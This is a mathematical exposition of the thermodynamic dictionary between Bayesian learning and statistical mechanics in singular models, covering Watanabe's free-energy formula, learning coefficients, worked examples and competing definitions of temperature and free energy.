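# The thermodynamic dictionary for Bayesian learning in singular models

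## Bayesian learning, singular models and the physics of heat: what the comparison needs

The thermodynamic dictionary for Bayesian learning is a set of correspondences between Bayesian statistics and statistical mechanics. In Bayesian statistics, a learner starts with a distribution over parameter values and reweights them as data come in. In statistical mechanics, physicists derive temperature, heat and entropy from the energies of microscopic states. Both subjects rely on integrals of exponentials with the same form, so a result in one is often a result in the other under a different name.

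The most important entries in the dictionary concern singular models, in which different parameter values can give the same probability distribution. Neural networks are singular, and so are most models with hidden variables. The standard large-sample formulas of statistics fail for these models. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s, provides replacements. Its central result is a formula for a quantity that statisticians and physicists both call free energy.

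### The statistical half

A statistical model is a family of distributions $p(x|w)$, one for each value of a parameter $w$, a list of $d$ real numbers. The data $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are independent draws from a true distribution $q(x)$, which may or may not belong to the family. The learner also needs a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability density over parameters that describes the learner's beliefs before seeing data.

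The likelihood of $w$ is the probability (or density) that it gives to the data, $\prod_i p(X_i|w)$. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and divides by the total:

$$p(w|X_1,\dots,X_n)=\frac{\varphi(w)\prod_{i} p(X_i|w)}{Z_n},\qquad Z_n=\int \varphi(w)\prod_{i} p(X_i|w)\,dw .$$

The left-hand side is the posterior. The divisor $Z_n$ is the evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model and prior together assign to the data before it is observed. Averaging $p(x|w)$ over the posterior gives the predictive distribution, the Bayesian forecast for the next observation.

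A coin of unknown bias is the smallest useful example. Let $w$ be the probability of heads, take a uniform prior on $[0,1]$, and suppose that ten tosses give seven heads in a particular order. The likelihood is $w^7(1-w)^3$, its integral is $Z_n = 1/1320$, and the predictive probability of heads on the next toss is $8/12$. A rival model with no parameters, in which the coin is fair, assigns that sequence probability $1/1024$, so it has slightly more evidence. Although $w=0.7$ fits the tosses better than $w=0.5$, the flexible model spread its probability over many sequences that did not occur.

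The empirical loss is the average negative log-likelihood,

$$L_n(w)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(X_i|w).$$

Engineers train neural networks by minimising functions like $L_n$, which is cross-entropy for a classifier and, up to constants, squared error for a regression with Gaussian noise. The likelihood is $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, so $Z_n=\int\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}dw$. The Bayesian free energy is $F_n=-\log Z_n$, so a lower value means more evidence. For the ten tosses, $F_n$ is $\log 1320\approx 7.19$ with the unknown bias and $6.93$ with the fair coin.

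The empirical loss changes from sample to sample. Its noise-free counterpart is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model at $w$,

$$K(w)=\int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x|w)}\,dx,$$

which is never negative and is zero only where $p(x|w)$ reproduces $q(x)$. By the law of large numbers, $L_n(w)$ approaches $K(w)$ plus the entropy of $q$, and that entropy does not depend on $w$. The empirical loss is therefore a noisy copy of $K$ at a shifted height, and the shape of $K$ near its minimum largely determines what the posterior looks like when $n$ is large. If the coin is in fact fair, $K(w)\approx 2(w-\tfrac12)^2$, an ordinary parabola. When no parameter reproduces $q$, the minimum of $K$ is above zero. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, then measures the divergence from the best distribution that the model can reach, which puts the minimum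 back at zero.

### What makes a model singular

Watanabe calls a model regular if the map from parameters to distributions is one-to-one and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. The Fisher information at $w$ measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameter moves away from $w$. If the matrix has a zero eigenvalue, the distribution does not change to first order along the corresponding eigenvector. If the truth is $p(x|w_0)$, the Fisher information at $w_0$ equals the matrix of second derivatives of $K$ at $w_0$.

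Take the regression $y=abx+\text{noise}$, with two parameters $a$ and $b$, standard normal noise, and inputs $x$ whose mean square is one. Suppose the true slope is zero. Then

$$K(a,b)=\tfrac12a^2b^2,$$

and the optimal parameters are all those with $ab=0$. They form a cross made of the two axes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the same function, up to the factor of one half, as his example of a singular loss. The Fisher information matrix has rows $(b^2,ab)$ and $(ab,a^2)$, so its determinant vanishes at every parameter. Along an arm of the cross there is one flat direction. At the crossing point every entry of the matrix is zero, and a quadratic approximation to $K$ there would be identically zero, which is useless.

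Replacing $ab$ with a single slope $c$ turns the example into an ordinary regular regression, but the prior must be transformed too. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and uniform on $[-1,1]$, then $c$ has density $\tfrac12\log(1/|c|)$, which is infinite at the true slope. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, reserve "singular" for models with duplicated parameters that cannot be removed by a change of coordinates, which excludes this regression. The broader definition is more useful because the regression's free energy still departs from the regular formula.

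The second case is a mixture of two normal distributions with unit variance, $\alpha\,\mathcal N(\mu_1,1)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal N(\mu_2,1)$, which Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, work through numerically. It has three parameters. If the data come from the single normal $\mathcal N(0,1)$, three lines of parameters fit them perfectly:

- both means are zero and the weight $\alpha$ is anything;
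- $\alpha=1$ and $\mu_1=0$, with $\mu_2$ free because the second component has no weight;
- $\alpha=0$ and $\mu_2=0$, with $\mu_1$ free.

Together the lines look like a letter H with one upright twisted through a right angle. If the data come from a genuine mixture of two different normals, only two parameter values are optimal, because swapping the component labels changes nothing, and each is at the bottom of its own quadratic bowl. The mixture model meets the definition of singular in both situations, but the regular asymptotics fail only in the first, so how singular a model is depends on the true distribution as well as on the model.

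Duplicate parameters are not required either. The family $\mathcal N(t^3,1)$, from *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (2026), has a different distribution for every $t$, but its Fisher information is zero at $t=0$, and $K(t)=t^6/2$ when that is the truth. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives a less contrived example, an equal mixture of two binomial distributions over two trials, with success probabilities $\tfrac12+\theta_1-\theta_2$ and $\tfrac12+\theta_2$. When the truth is $\theta_1=\theta_2=0$, the leading terms of the divergence are $\theta_1^2+8\theta_2^4$. The divergence is quadratic in $\theta_1$ but quartic, and so much flatter, in $\theta_2$, although no other nearby parameter fits the truth.

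In neural networks, many different parameter settings compute the same function. Permuting the hidden units of a layer leaves the function unchanged, but this is a mild problem by itself because it only produces separate copies of each solution. Continuous families of equivalent parameters are more serious. In Levine's example, a weight matrix has a column of zeros, so the corresponding row of the preceding matrix can take any value without changing the function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) describes such networks as highly singular for this reason. Watanabe's list of singular models also includes reduced-rank regression, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models, and his rule of thumb is that a model with hierarchical layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules is singular.

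### Watanabe's free-energy formula

For singular and regular models alike, as $n$ grows,

$$F_n=nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

Here $w_0$ is any parameter that minimises $K$, and the first term is the total loss of the best available distribution on the sample. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is a positive rational number, the exponent with which the prior volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. The multiplicity $m$ is an integer between $1$ and $d$. The symbol $O_p(1)$ stands for a random remainder for which, given any probability below one, some fixed bound holds with at least that probability at all large $n$. The double logarithm grows very slowly and is about 2.6 at a million data points.

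(Signs deserve some care when reading the literature. In the expansion of $\log Z_n$ all three explicit terms change sign, but Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, changes only the first.)

When the truth is regular for the model and the prior is positive there, $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$. Substituting the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat w$ for $w_0$, which in a regular model alters the result only by a bounded amount, gives

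$$F_n\approx nL_n(\hat w)+\frac d2\log n .$$

The right-hand side is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. (Some authors multiply it by two or reverse its sign.) It adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\log n$ per parameter to a term for the model's best fit. The penalty has this form because the likelihood of a regular model is close to a Gaussian near its peak, with a width of order $n^{-1/2}$ in every direction. The approximation is close even for the ten coin tosses, where the best fit contributes 6.11 and the penalty $\tfrac12\log 10$ is 1.15, giving 7.26 compared with the exact 7.19.

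The penalty can be much smaller in a singular model. If the prior is positive at the optimal parameters, $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$. The examples above compare as follows.

| Model and truth | $d/2$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with a bias strictly between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $\mathcal N(t^3,1)$, truth at $t=0$ | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| $y=abx+$ noise, true slope zero | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
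| Equal mixture of two binomials, truth a single binomial | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Mixture of two normals, truth a genuine mixture | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Mixture of two normals, truth a single normal | 3/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

For the regression with 1,000 data points, the BIC penalty is 6.9. The singular formula gives $3.5-1.9$, or about 1.5, before the bounded remainder.

Drton and Plummer checked the last two rows by simulation. They drew 200 datasets at each sample size from 50 to 100 in steps of ten, and computed the evidence for each by averaging the likelihood over ten million draws from the prior. They then divided the evidence by the likelihood under the true distribution, took twice the logarithm, and plotted the average against $\log n$. The slope of that line should be $-2\lambda$. With data from a mixture (weights 0.4 and 0.6, means $-2$ and $2$), the slope was $-2.98$, where the formula gives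 $-3$. With data from $\mathcal N(0,1)$, it was $-1.62$, where the formula gives $-1.5$ and the parameter count gives $-3$. Sample sizes that span only a factor of two cannot estimate an exponent very precisely, but the parameter count is plainly wrong in the second case. At 1,000 observations, using $\lambda = 3/2$ instead of $3/4$ understates the evidence for the mixture model by a factor of about 180, leaving aside the constants.

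The formula does not hold for every model. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) sorts its conditions into two groups: analyticity of the log density ratio, and milder requirements of integrability and regularity. In more detail, Watanabe assumes that

- the parameters fill a closed and bounded region whose boundary is given by analytic functions;
- the prior is smooth and positive, or goes to zero only in the manner of an analytic function;
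- the log ratio between the best distribution and the model has a convergent power series in $w$ and enough finite moments;
- near the optimal set, the mean square of that log ratio is at most a constant times its mean, which is $K(w)$.

The last condition holds if the model can represent the truth exactly, or if the truth is regular for it. It can fail when the model cannot represent the truth exactly and the truth is singular for it. This matters because large models of real data are probably in that position. Normal mixtures do not meet the analyticity condition as stated, but Watanabe extends the result to them by a separate argument. A prior that vanishes at the singularities can push $\lambda$ above $d/2$. The data must also be independent and identically distributed, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas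 and Tsukahara, 2026) lists removing that assumption as an open research direction.

Using $\lambda$ and $m$ in practice is also difficult because both depend on the true distribution, which the statistician is trying to find. Replacing $w_0$ with the best-fitting parameter is not always safe. Drton and Plummer note that, for normal mixtures with unbounded means, the maximum of the log-likelihood ratio grows like $\log\log n$.

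### The physical half: one oscillator

Statistical mechanics describes a system by its possible states and the energy $E$ of each. A system that exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature $T$ moves among its states. The probability of each state follows the Boltzmann distribution, which is proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$, where $\beta=1/T$ is the inverse temperature in units that make Boltzmann's constant equal to one. At low temperature nearly all the probability is on the states of lowest energy, and at high temperature it spreads out.

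A harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, has a state with two coordinates, the displacement $s$ and the velocity $v$. With mass $M$ and spring stiffness $\kappa$ its energy is $E=\tfrac12Mv^2+\tfrac12\kappa s^2$. The partition function is the sum of the Boltzmann factors over all states. As the states form a continuum, the sum is an integral, and physicists count states in cells of some fixed area $A$:

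$$Z(\beta)=\frac1A\iint e^{-\beta E}\,ds\,dv=\frac{2\pi}{A\beta\sqrt{M\kappa}}=\frac{T}{T_0},\qquad T_0=\frac{A\sqrt{M\kappa}}{2\pi}.$$

The remaining quantities follow from $Z$ by taking logarithms and derivatives. The definitions in the table are those that LaMont and Wiggins list.

| Quantity | Definition | Value for the oscillator |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy $F$ | $-\beta^{-1}\log Z$ | $T\log(T_0/T)$ |
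| Average energy $U$ | $\partial_\beta(\beta F)$ | $T$ |
| Entropy $S$ | $\beta^2\,\partial_\beta F$ | $1+\log(T/T_0)$ |
| Heat capacity $C$ | $-\beta^2\,\partial_\beta^2(\beta F)$ | $1$ |

The average energy $U$ is the mean of $E$ under the Boltzmann distribution. It equals $T$ because each of the two squared terms in the energy contributes $T/2$, whatever the mass and stiffness. The entropy $S$ is the logarithm of the effective number of cells over which the state is spread. It is negative when the oscillator is so cold that its typical region is smaller than one cell. The sign depends on the cell size because entropy on a continuum has meaning only relative to a reference measure. The values in the table satisfy $F=U-TS$.

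Heat capacity is the rise in average energy per unit rise in temperature. For the oscillator, it is 1 at every temperature. Heat capacity also equals $\beta^2$ times the variance of the energy. The oscillator's energy follows an exponential distribution with mean $T$ and variance $T^2$, so this formula again gives $\beta^2T^2=1$. A physicist could therefore find the heat capacity from the energy's fluctuations at one temperature, without heating anything.

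### Why anyone compares the two

The evidence $Z_n=\int\varphi(w)e^{-nL_n(w)}dw$ has the form of a partition function, with parameters in place of states and the total loss $nL_n(w)$ in place of energy. *Learning Capacity* (2023) introduces the integral under both names. LaMont and Wiggins, who credit the observation to Jaynes, Balasubramanian and many others, wanted to use the physicists' standard procedure of differentiating $Z$ to get measurable properties, in the hope that the statistical versions would also be meaningful. The oscillator gives some grounds for that hope. Its $\beta F$ is $\log\beta$ plus a constant, and the coefficient of the logarithm is its heat capacity, which is half the number of squared terms in its energy. In the BIC, the coefficient of $\log n$ is half the number of parameters. If $\lambda$ is a kind of heat capacity, it might be possible to estimate it from fluctuations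 when calculating it by algebraic geometry is too hard.

Plummer has a more practical motive. He turns to physical response functions because the invariants of singular learning theory are difficult to interpret in finite samples. But the counterpart of heat capacity is not settled. LaMont and Wiggins differentiate with respect to sample size, and their counterpart tends to $\lambda$. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) instead varies an exponent on the likelihood, and its table of correspondences matches specific heat with the singular fluctuation, which generally does not equal $\lambda$ in singular models.

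## The dictionary entry by entry, and the two choices of temperature

The disagreement about heat capacity comes from a disagreement about temperature. Bayes' rule contains no temperature, so we must either add one through an exponent on the likelihood or use something already in the problem that behaves like one, such as the sample size. Most of the dictionary is the same under both choices.

The table uses the exponent $\beta$ except in its last three rows. The partition function is $Z(\beta)=\int\varphi(w)e^{-\beta nL_n(w)}dw$, and $\mathbb E_\beta$ and $\mathrm{Var}_\beta$ are the mean and variance under the tempered posterior, which is proportional to $\varphi(w)e^{-\beta nL_n(w)}$. The layout follows LaMont and Wiggins's table.

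| Physics | Bayesian learning | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| State | Parameter $w$ | Definition |
| Energy of a state | Total loss $nL_n(w)$ | Definition |
| Weight of a state, apart from its energy | Prior $\varphi(w)$ | Definition |
| Disorder frozen into the energy | The data | Definition |
| Inverse temperature | Exponent $\beta$ on the likelihood | Definition |
| Boltzmann distribution | Tempered posterior; the ordinary posterior at $\beta=1$ | Definition |
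| Partition function | $Z(\beta)$; the evidence at $\beta=1$ | Definition |
| Free energy times $\beta$ | $-\log Z(\beta)$; $F_n$ at $\beta=1$ | Definition |
| Average energy | $\mathbb E_\beta[nL_n]=-\partial_\beta\log Z$ | Short derivation |
| Entropy | $-\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior},\text{prior})$ | Short derivation |
| Heat capacity | $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(nL_n)=\beta^2\partial^2_\beta\log Z$ | Short derivation |
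| Inverse temperature | Sample size $n$ | Interpretation |
| Average energy | Loss on a data point left out of the sample | Interpretation |
| Heat capacity | Learning capacity | Interpretation |

The definitions need no argument, but they add no information, since renaming the evidence does not make it easier to compute. The derivations take a line or two of calculus and hold for any model and dataset for which the integrals converge. The interpretations require a further decision that a statistician could reasonably decline to make. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, gives a similar table and describes the equivalence as formal, meaning that the two fields share a mathematical framework but differ in nature and principle.

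LaMont and Wiggins call the prior the density of states. Physicists usually use that term for the number of states per unit of energy. Its Bayesian counterpart is the prior mass per unit of excess loss, which depends on the loss as well as the prior. Watanabe more neutrally calls the prior the weight of $w$. In physics this weight is often constant.

The zero of energy is also a choice. In the 2024 review, the energy is the full negative log-likelihood. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, instead uses the log-likelihood ratio between the best distribution in the model and the distribution at $w$, which makes the energy zero at the optimal parameters. Subtracting a constant from the energy doesn't change the posterior and shifts the free energy by the same constant. The shift doesn't affect model comparison if it is the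 same for every model. For continuous data, the normalised free energy also has the advantage of not depending on the units of measurement, whereas recording lengths in millimetres instead of metres adds $n\log 1000$ to $F_n$.

### Energy minus entropy

Take the logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior. By Bayes' rule it is

$$\log\frac{p(w|X_1,\dots,X_n)}{\varphi(w)}=-nL_n(w)+F_n .$$

Now average both sides over the posterior. The left side becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior to the prior, and $F_n$ is a constant, so

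$$F_n=\mathbb E_{\text{post}}[nL_n(w)]+\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior},\text{prior}).$$

This identity is exact at every sample size, for both singular and regular models. It matches the physical formula $F=U-TS$ at $T=1$ if the entropy $S$ is minus the divergence. At other temperatures the same steps give $-\log Z(\beta)=\beta\,\mathbb E_\beta[nL_n]+\mathrm{KL}$, where $\mathrm{KL}$ is now the divergence from the tempered posterior to the prior. Dividing by $\beta=1/T$ gives $F=U-TS$ again.

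This entropy is zero when the posterior equals the prior and negative otherwise. If the posterior were the prior restricted to a region holding a fraction $v$ of its mass, the entropy would be $\log v$. For the ten coin tosses with seven heads, the free energy of 7.19 is the sum of an average energy of 6.55 and a divergence of 0.64. The fair coin has energy 6.93 and no parameter to learn, so its divergence is zero. The flexible model fits better on average over its posterior, by 0.38, but its divergence is larger than this advantage, so its free energy is higher.

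The prior serves as the reference for entropy, as the cell size did for the oscillator. Without a reference, entropy depends on the coordinates. For example, expressing the coin's bias as a percentage instead of a fraction raises the ordinary entropy $-\int p\log p$ by $\log 100$, but doesn't change the divergence from the prior.

The identity extends to any distribution $r$ over parameters. The sum $\mathbb E_r[nL_n]+\mathrm{KL}(r,\text{prior})$ exceeds $F_n$ by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(r,\text{posterior})$, so the posterior minimises it. Wang's lecture notes *Inference and statistical physics* prove the physical version, in which the Boltzmann distribution minimises energy minus temperature times entropy. Wang's Bayesian example uses a uniform prior, the only case in which relative and ordinary entropy differ by just a constant, so the distinction matters for any other prior.

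### A Gaussian mean, worked in full

Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with unknown mean $w$ and variance one, the prior on $w$ is standard normal, and the truth is $w=0$. Set the energy to zero at the truth. With $\bar x$ for the sample mean, the energy is

$$nL_n(w)-nL_n(0)=\tfrac n2w^2-n\bar xw .$$

Multiplying by the prior and completing the square gives the normalised evidence,

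$$\frac{Z_n}{e^{-nL_n(0)}}=\frac1{\sqrt{n+1}}\exp\!\left(\frac{n^2\bar x^2}{2(n+1)}\right),$$

and a normal posterior with mean $n\bar x/(n+1)$ and variance $1/(n+1)$. The expected value of $\bar x^2$ is $1/n$, so every term of the energy-minus-entropy identity has a closed form after averaging over datasets.

| Quantity, averaged over datasets | Formula | At $n=99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average energy | $-\dfrac{n}{2(n+1)^2}$ | $-0.005$ |
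| KL from posterior to prior | $\tfrac12\log(n+1)-\dfrac{n^2}{2(n+1)^2}$ | $1.813$ |
| Normalised free energy | $\tfrac12\log(n+1)-\dfrac{n}{2(n+1)}$ | $1.808$ |

The divergence makes up almost all of the free energy. The average energy is tiny because two effects cancel. The energy is lowest at $\bar x$ instead of zero because the model can fit the noise a little, and this lowers the energy by $n\bar x^2/2$, or ½ on average. The posterior's spread around that lowest point raises the average energy by almost exactly ½.

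The data narrow the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, which adds $\log 10\approx2.30$ to the divergence. The posterior is close to the centre of the prior, where the prior density is highest, and this subtracts almost ½. Watanabe's large-sample formula with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ gives $\tfrac12\log 99\approx2.30$, so the bounded remainder here averages about $-0.49$.

These are averages, and a single dataset can differ considerably from them. If $\bar x=0.3$, three standard errors from the truth, the normalised free energy is $-2.1$, so the model with a free mean has more evidence than the true distribution. The normalised free energy is negative in about 3% of samples.

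The expected normalised free energy also depends on the true mean $w_0$. It equals $\tfrac12\log(n+1)+\tfrac{n(w_0^2-1)}{2(n+1)}$, which at $n=99$ is 1.81 for $w_0=0$ and 6.26 for $w_0=3$. LaMont and Wiggins use the same model but draw the true mean from the prior, so their average is $\tfrac12\log(n+1)$, or 2.30. Both this figure and the 1.81 for $w_0=0$ are correct, though they differ by about half a unit.

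### Temperature as an exponent on the likelihood

When $\beta$ changes, the data and the energy function stay the same. This is why the derivations are so short. Differentiating $\log Z(\beta)$ under the integral sign brings down a factor of $-nL_n(w)$, and dividing by $Z(\beta)$ turns the result into an average:

$$-\frac{d}{d\beta}\log Z(\beta)=\mathbb E_\beta[nL_n],\qquad \frac{d^2}{d\beta^2}\log Z(\beta)=\mathrm{Var}_\beta(nL_n).$$

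Plummer states more generally that, for any function $f$ of the parameters whose averages exist, the derivative of $\mathbb E_\beta[f]$ with respect to $\beta$ is the covariance of $f$ with the log-likelihood. In the Gaussian example, the tempered posterior has mean $\beta n\bar x/(1+\beta n)$. Differentiating this mean and computing the covariance both give $n\bar x/(1+\beta n)^2$. These results require neither averaging over datasets nor a limit of large $n$.

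At $\beta=0$ the tempered posterior is the prior, and as $\beta\to\infty$ it collapses onto the maximum-likelihood estimate if that estimate is unique. Intermediate values are useful in computation because the energy barriers shrink in proportion to $\beta$, so a sampler that gets stuck at $\beta=1$ may move freely at a lower value. LaMont and Wiggins grant these advantages but object that $\beta$ was not already part of Bayesian statistics, and that only $\beta=1$ is Bayesian. The second objection is correct as long as the model stays the same. At $\beta=\tfrac12$ the tempered posterior is a well-defined distribution, but it does not describe what a learner who believes the model and the prior should conclude from the data.

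### Temperature as sample size

LaMont and Wiggins therefore use $n$ itself as the inverse temperature, a choice they credit to Vijay Balasubramanian. It is still the main claim of the journal version, *Correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2019). Intuitively, a small sample leaves many parameters plausible, as a high temperature leaves many states occupied, and a large sample confines the posterior to a small region. Every value of $n$ also gives an ordinary Bayesian posterior. LaMont and Wiggins make this choice mainly because the average energy then measures how well the model predicts data outside the sample.

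The difficulty is that the hundredth data point changes the energy function as well as its scale. In the Gaussian example, write $\xi=\sqrt n\,\bar x$, which is a standard normal random variable at every $n$. The tempered energy is

$$\beta\left(\tfrac n2w^2-\sqrt n\,\xi w\right).$$

Doubling $\beta$ doubles both terms. Doubling $n$ doubles the first, the noise-free part $nK(w)$, but multiplies the typical size of the noise term by only $\sqrt2$. So 198 data points at $\beta=\tfrac12$ are not equivalent to 99 points at $\beta=1$. The noise-free parts of the energy agree, but the expected normalised values of $-\log Z$ are 2.06 and 1.81. Without the noise, $Z$ would depend on $\beta$ and $n$ only through their product, and the two choices of temperature would be the same. The mismatch is general, because Watanabe's 2010 paper gives a version of this split for singular models. In suitable coordinates,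 the energy is $n$ times a product of even powers, minus $\sqrt n$ times the square root of that product times a random function of order one.

Sample size is also a whole number, so LaMont and Wiggins replace derivatives with differences. Their average energy is the change in $-\log Z_n$ when one data point is removed, averaged over all $n$ choices of that point. This is leave-one-out cross-validation, an estimate of test loss. To compute learning capacities, they return to smooth derivatives for simplicity. The resulting error is small in large samples and considerable in small ones. With the true mean drawn from the prior, the difference between $n=98$ and $n=99$ is 0.00503, and the derivative at $n=99$ is 0.00500. The difference between $n=0$ and $n=1$ is 0.35, and the derivative at $n=1$ is 0.25.

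The two temperatures give different answers even when $n$ is large. The next table shows the Gaussian example at $n=99$ with the truth at zero, averaged over datasets. The sample-size column uses differences, and each free energy or average energy per data point in it is multiplied by $n$ to make the columns comparable.

| | From $\beta$, at $\beta=1$ | From $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised free energy | 1.81 | 1.81 |
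| Average energy | $-0.005$ | 0.49 |
| Entropy | $-1.81$ | $-1.32$ |

The two choices of temperature give the same free energy, because the integral is the same, but divide it differently into energy and entropy. With $\beta$, the average energy is the posterior's loss on the data that produced it. Fitting the noise in those data lowers this loss, but does not lower the loss on a left-out data point. LaMont and Wiggins interpret their entropy as the logarithm of the number of models consistent with the data. With a normalised prior, however, this entropy becomes more and more negative as data accumulate, so it can at best be the logarithm of a fraction. They accept this, and replace the prior with an unnormalised density of models when they want a count.

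$\beta$ is the better choice of inverse temperature for exact statements about one posterior. When the question is how learning improves with more data, the variable of interest is $n$, and calling it an inverse temperature is a helpful analogy with a known error.

Temperature does not measure training time under either choice. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, study networks that fit their training data early but begin to generalise only much later, and abruptly. They warn against identifying sample size with training time, since the dataset is fixed throughout training. They use free energy to rank the competing solutions, while the timing of the switch depends on the optimiser's dynamics. Simulated annealing, which Wang describes, lowers a temperature step by step as it runs, but that temperature is a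 setting of the search algorithm and is unrelated to the amount of data.

### Three free energies and a misplaced prior

Authors attach the name "free energy" to three quantities, and the formulas that are true of one are often false of another.

| Free energy | Used by | Term in $\log n$ | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log Z$ | Watanabe in 2012, Cullen and colleagues | $\lambda\log n$ | In $\beta$: average energy |
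| $-\frac1\beta\log Z$ | Watanabe in 2024, Plummer | $\frac\lambda\beta\log n$ | In $\beta$: entropy divided by $\beta^2$ |
| $-\frac1n\log Z$ | LaMont and Wiggins | $\frac\lambda n\log n$ | In $n$: entropy divided by $n^2$ |

At $\beta=1$ the first two coincide, which is probably why the confusion persists, but it causes errors when someone differentiates with respect to $\beta$. Watanabe's 2024 review defines the free energy with the factor $1/\beta$, then derives an estimator of the evidence by assuming that the free energy is zero at $\beta=0$ and that its derivative is the average energy. Both assumptions hold for $-\log Z$ but not for the quantity the review defines. As $\beta$ goes to zero, $-\frac1\beta\log Z$ tends to the average of the total loss over the prior. For the ten coin tosses, its derivative at $\beta=1$ is $-0.64$, the negative of the divergence, whereas the average energy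 is $6.55$. The estimator is unaffected, because Watanabe's 2012 derivation uses $-\log Z$ throughout.

Some other traps are smaller:

- The learning coefficient of LaMont and Wiggins is $\gamma=2\lambda$, so copying their value into Watanabe's formula doubles the penalty.
- Their free energy for a gas particle contains $\log(\beta/\beta_0)$ in the main text and $\log(\beta_0/\beta)$ in an appendix; the main text is right.
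- Plummer's heat capacity is the variance of the log-likelihood without the factor $\beta^2$. At $\beta=0.1$ that makes it a hundred times the physicists' value. For the oscillator it would turn a constant heat capacity into one that grows as $T^2$.
- Wang writes $W$ for negative energy, so Wang's Boltzmann weight is $e^{W/T}$ and the optimum is a maximum.

A subtler mistake is to overlook whether the prior is a weight on the states or part of the energy, with $-\log\varphi(w)$ added to $nL_n(w)$. The choice makes no difference at $\beta=1$, but it does at other temperatures. Watanabe's 2012 definition treats the prior as a weight, so only the likelihood is raised to the power $\beta$. If the prior is part of the energy, it is raised to the power $\beta$ too, and the distribution is proportional to $\left(\varphi(w)e^{-nL_n(w)}\right)^\beta$.

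| Gaussian example | Prior as weight | Prior in the energy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\beta n\bar x/(1+\beta n)$ | $n\bar x/(n+1)$ |
| Variance | $1/(1+\beta n)$ | $1/(\beta(n+1))$ |
| Limit as $\beta\to0$ | The prior | No distribution; the mass spreads over the whole line |
| Limit as $\beta\to\infty$ | Maximum likelihood, $\bar x$ | Posterior mode, $n\bar x/(n+1)$ |

With 99 data points and $\beta=0.01$, the variances are 0.50 and 1.00. The second version also depends on the choice of coordinates, because a power of a density does not transform as a density. Any argument that starts from $Z(0)=1$ requires the first version. The second is easy to adopt by accident when training neural networks, because the loss often includes a penalty on the squared size of the weights. That penalty is the negative log of a Gaussian prior, up to a constant, so dividing the whole loss by a temperature tempers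 the prior as well as the likelihood.

### What has no counterpart

Physicists obtain the Boltzmann distribution by placing a small system in contact with a heat bath, a much larger system with which it exchanges energy. The total energy is conserved, and the bath sets the temperature. Bayesian learning has no counterpart to the bath or to this conservation law. The posterior has its exponential form because independent probabilities multiply, and $\beta=1$ comes from the rule for conditional probability. Two posteriors cannot be brought into contact to reach a common temperature, and the total loss changes with every new data point without a compensating change in any other quantity.

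Some algorithms add the heat bath or the dynamics that the posterior lacks. Watanabe's 2024 review equates the physicists' Langevin equation with gradient descent plus random noise, where the noise acts as the bath. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Plummer uses for sampling, gives the parameters fictitious momenta and moves them along paths of nearly constant fictitious energy. These features belong to the algorithm, since the posterior would be the same if someone computed the integral on a grid.

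Work is a less clear-cut case. In physics, work on a system changes the energies of its states, and heat changes how the system is distributed over them. A new data point changes the energy of every parameter, so we can define work as the new point's loss averaged over the old posterior, and heat as the effect of the update. But the learner does no physical work, and nobody could extract any from the posterior. The computer that runs the calculation uses electricity and gives off heat, but $F_n$ does not measure either.

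In Watanabe's theory, the number of parameters stays fixed while the sample size $n$ grows, which is closer to cooling a small physical system towards absolute zero than to enlarging it. Statistical physicists usually take the thermodynamic limit instead, letting the number of particles grow without limit at a fixed temperature, which makes bulk properties sharp. Watanabe's review notes that physicists can take this limit for learning machines with a homogeneous structure, such as a model that is linear in its parameters, but that it may not exist for hierarchical networks with complicated singularities.

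## How physicists and statisticians came to write learning as a Gibbs measure, 1989 to 1997

The people who built the dictionary worked in two different limits. Physicists who wanted to predict how a large network improves with more examples let the numbers of weights and examples grow together. Researchers who wanted to choose between models kept the number of parameters fixed as they added data. Both groups wrote the learner's state as a Gibbs measure, the mathematicians' name for a Boltzmann distribution, but they gave $\beta$ several meanings.

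### An additive error becomes a distribution over networks

Researchers at Bell Laboratories wanted to know what makes a neural network generalise. In *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1988), they treated learning as a stepwise reduction in the entropy of an architecture. In their simulations, limiting which inputs each intermediate unit received lowered this entropy before training and improved generalisation.

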